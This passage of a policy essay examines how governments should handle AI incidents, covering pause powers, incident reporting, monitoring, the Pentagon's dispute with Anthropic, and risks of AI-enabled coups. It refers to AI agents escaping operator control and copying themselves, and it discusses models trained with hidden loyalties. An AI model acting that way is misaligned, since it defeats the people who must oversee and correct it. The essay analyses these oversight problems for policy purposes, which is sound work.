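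The advantage is that officials don't have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. But they can't use a system designed for floods and epidemics to recognise a dangerous model. Zhang and colleagues find that China's preventive measures remain underdeveloped, and that its AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these measures to building codes for fire resistance, and contrast them with fire escapes.

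The Chinese system also shows how officials can use safety powers for other purposes, such as blocking a model that criticises the government. Before releasing a model that could influence public opinion, a company must register it and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that the model upholds "core socialist values".

### Britain's civilian testers

Britain's main experts on advanced AI work for the AI Security Institute, part of a civilian department. The institute has no power to make a developer hand over a model or switch one off. In a cyberattack, ministers would turn to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Cabinet Office would coordinate the response to a wider emergency. The institute's experts therefore advise the officials managing a crisis without having to run the response themselves.

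This arrangement suits a country whose institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and can hire good staff. Its two weaknesses are that the department housing the institute is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow, and that no single body has a clear duty to stop an AI agent that is out of control.

### The Homeland Security merger

The United States could also merge its scattered AI offices into one new agency. It tried something similar on a much larger scale after the attacks of September 2001. The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 combined 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees, into a new department, and most of the agencies joined it on 1 March 2003.

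The merger worked best where people already did related jobs in the same place. Customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors had worked side by side at the border for three different departments. Under a single agency, one officer could check a traveller's passport and luggage. In 2018, Congress created CISA within the merged department to handle civilian cyber defence.

The merger caused problems for years. The Government Accountability Office put it on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list two decades later. FEMA no longer reported directly to the president and lost some of its work on preparedness. The merger was one of several reasons FEMA responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress gave FEMA back many of its functions the following year and restricted the department's power to remove them again. Congress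 was slower to reorganise its own committees. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks found in 2004 that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

The FBI and the CIA, which had failed to share information before the attacks, stayed outside the department. A merger of AI offices could go wrong in the same way, by moving those that are easy to move and leaving out the ones that most need to cooperate. CAISI could also lose some of its few experts in the merger.

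Naming a lead in advance would be quicker. For unauthorised actions by AI agents, the best lead would probably be a civilian technical regulator with the power to order a pause, with the FBI handling misuse and theft and FEMA looking after the public. Until Congress creates that regulator, an intelligence chief with the president's attention may be better than nobody in charge.

### Secrecy against shared learning

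Secrecy has good uses after an AI incident. A detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a power company would also help criminals, and many other companies may not have fixed the same flaw. Developers may be franker with officials if their competitors won't read what they say.

The case for sharing is that developers train similar agents in similar ways, so one company's accident is often a warning to others. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Toh adds that officials should explain decisions about AI safety in public because those decisions have such large public consequences.

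The NSA's handling of a flaw in Windows shows how secrecy can do harm. According to press reports, the agency used the flaw for spying for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after losing control of its hacking tool, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and North Korean hackers used it in May in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. The NSA may have collected valuable intelligence in those five years, but the hospitals had no say in whether it kept the flaw secret.

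Officials often need only delay disclosure. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Officials could do the same with AI incidents, telling victims and other developers at once and the public a few months later. Congress would have to make this a legal duty, because putting the work in a civilian department does not guarantee openness. CAISI, a civilian body, has stopped publishing its findings, while the British institute, which has much the same job, published an embarrassing account of its own agents' behaviour in July 2026.

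### Speed against due process

If an AI agent is copying itself, it can keep spreading during a legal dispute. American law already lets officials act first in some emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten food without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. An order to pause a model would be milder in one respect, since the developer could restart it if the officials were wrong.

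A hearing protects people from honest mistakes as well as malice. In the first week after the Hugging Face attack was discovered, nobody outside OpenAI could have said with confidence whose agents were responsible, and a hasty order might have named the wrong company. A developer may also know something officials don't, such as that a hospital's emergency department depends on the model.

Speed and fairness conflict less if the first order is short. Congress could let an official pause a model for 48 hours after giving written reasons, and require a judge to hear from the developer before approving a longer pause. That would be fast enough for most breakouts that anyone could still contain, and fairer than the unexplained June export order against Anthropic.

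### Monitoring against privacy

Officials would find a stolen or runaway model more easily if they knew who was renting large numbers of advanced chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but it does not appear to have completed the rule. Similarly, banks must already identify their customers and report cash transactions of more than $10,000.

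Monitoring what people type into a chatbot is much more intrusive than monitoring who rents large numbers of advanced chips, and it produces many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack, and software flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Police could not investigate them all, and the government would have innocent people's private conversations on file. Far fewer customers rent a thousand advanced chips at once, and these rentals reveal little about their private lives.

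AI may also change what agencies can do with data they already have. In a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that agencies buy sensitive information about Americans from commercial brokers and could use AI to analyze it, tracking people's movements, monitoring their speech and profiling them in large numbers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The two groups say no statute stops an agency from buying similar data without one.

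Supporters of monitoring can reply that a government that doesn't know who is running powerful models will learn of a disaster only when it happens. This is a good argument for keeping records of the largest chip rentals, with strict rules on who may see them. It does not justify reading everyone's chats, since developers already look for abuse on their own services and the police can get a warrant for a suspect's records. Neither rental records nor chat monitoring would find a small model running on someone's home computer.

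### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI and also helps to police it. As a large customer, it can demand safer products without waiting for a new law, and its staff learn how the models behave. But officials could also use their security powers to win a contract dispute, as Anthropic says they did against it in 2026.

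Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see how the department used the model.

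On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

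The best case for the Pentagon is that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse to help during an operation, and that elected leaders should decide which lawful weapons the country uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that judges should review security decisions but says commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

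Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Groups with quite different politics supported the company in court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also carries the names of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute.

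The government used two laws to label Anthropic a threat, and courts have reached different results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a threat. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

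On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The two judges in the majority saw no need to find a bad motive, because what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its stated restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

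*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had to win only once to keep Claude out of defence work, including work by contractors. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

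Emil Michael's position shows why the two roles conflict. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote the memorandum against it, and now leads the Force's work on incident reporting. Anthropic would report its mistakes through a system designed by an official who has said the government cannot trust the company. Nobody has shown that Michael has misused a report. But a company in a contract dispute has an obvious reason to report less, and the government could easily remove that reason by giving the system to a civilian agency that buys little AI.

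### Capable agencies and the people who command them

An agency that can find a hidden AI system can probably also find a president's opponents. American agencies have abused such abilities before. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as an attempt to make him kill himself.

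The FBI needed many people to do this, and any of them could have refused or told a reporter. Someone who wants to seize power has usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate too. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, for example, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and legislators voted to end martial law within about three hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, because AI systems in the same role might simply obey.

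Davidson and colleagues identify three main risks:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would stay hidden when the army or the government started using it.
- A small group could have sole access to models that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

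Proposed safeguards against an AI-assisted coup include rules against AI systems helping with one, checks for hidden loyalties in those systems, and access to the best models for more than one institution. A security agency could apply these by requiring its AI agents to follow the law even when a senior official orders otherwise, and to keep records that outsiders can inspect. The argument for these safeguards is partly speculative, because nobody has carried out such a coup and today's agents make many mistakes. But the rules would be easier to introduce before an agency depends on AI agents.

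Keeping the agencies weak would not solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues also worry about the heads of AI companies, and a government without experts or inspection powers could not discover a loyalty that a company had hidden in its model. The public also cannot rely on a company's contract terms, so if Congress wants to limit mass surveillance of Americans, it will have to put that limit into law. Anthropic refused to permit such surveillance, but Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

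### What each check would catch

No single check would catch every abuse, as the table shows.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Court warrants | Searches without evidence of a crime | Data the government buys, and orders that involve no search |
| Triggers defined in statute | Emergency powers used in an ordinary dispute | Officials who misstate the facts |
| Expiry dates | Powers that outlast the emergency | Routine renewal |
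| Inspectors general | Errors and misconduct recorded in an agency's own files | Anything they look at after a president has dismissed them |
| Reports to Congress | Secret policies that Congress never intended | Abuses that most members support |
| Separating safety inquiries from prosecution | Mistakes that engineers would hide from a prosecutor | Crimes, unless the inquiry refers them to the police |

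Judges are a weaker check when they hear only one side or when the government says that lives are at stake. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would have a firmer basis for review if the statute defined when a power could be used. For a power to pause a model, the law might require evidence that an AI agent is acting outside its operator's control, that it threatens serious harm, and that the operator can't or won't stop it. A contract dispute would plainly not meet those conditions.

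Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 limits when ministers can make emergency regulations and how long those regulations last. Ministers can make them if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and if existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No British government appears to have used these powers, even during the pandemic.

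Expiry dates work when renewal requires a vote. The NSA once collected records of most Americans' phone calls with the repeated approval of a secret court. In 2014 an independent privacy board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The law behind the programme was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to decide, and Congress ended the bulk collection. By contrast, presidents can renew a national emergency themselves, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

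Inspectors general can find what judges have missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

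Congress discovered COINTELPRO's full extent only in 1975 and 1976, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated with its own staff and subpoenas. A private briefing is a much weaker check. After a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because secrecy kept him from consulting his staff or any experts. Reports on AI emergencies should therefore go to committees whose staff have clearances and some technical training.

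The last check depends on companies believing that what they disclose won't be held against them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to Zhang and colleagues. If American law had a similar rule, prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence. The rule would have to bind the defence department too, because a company can lose more from being blacklisted than from a fine.
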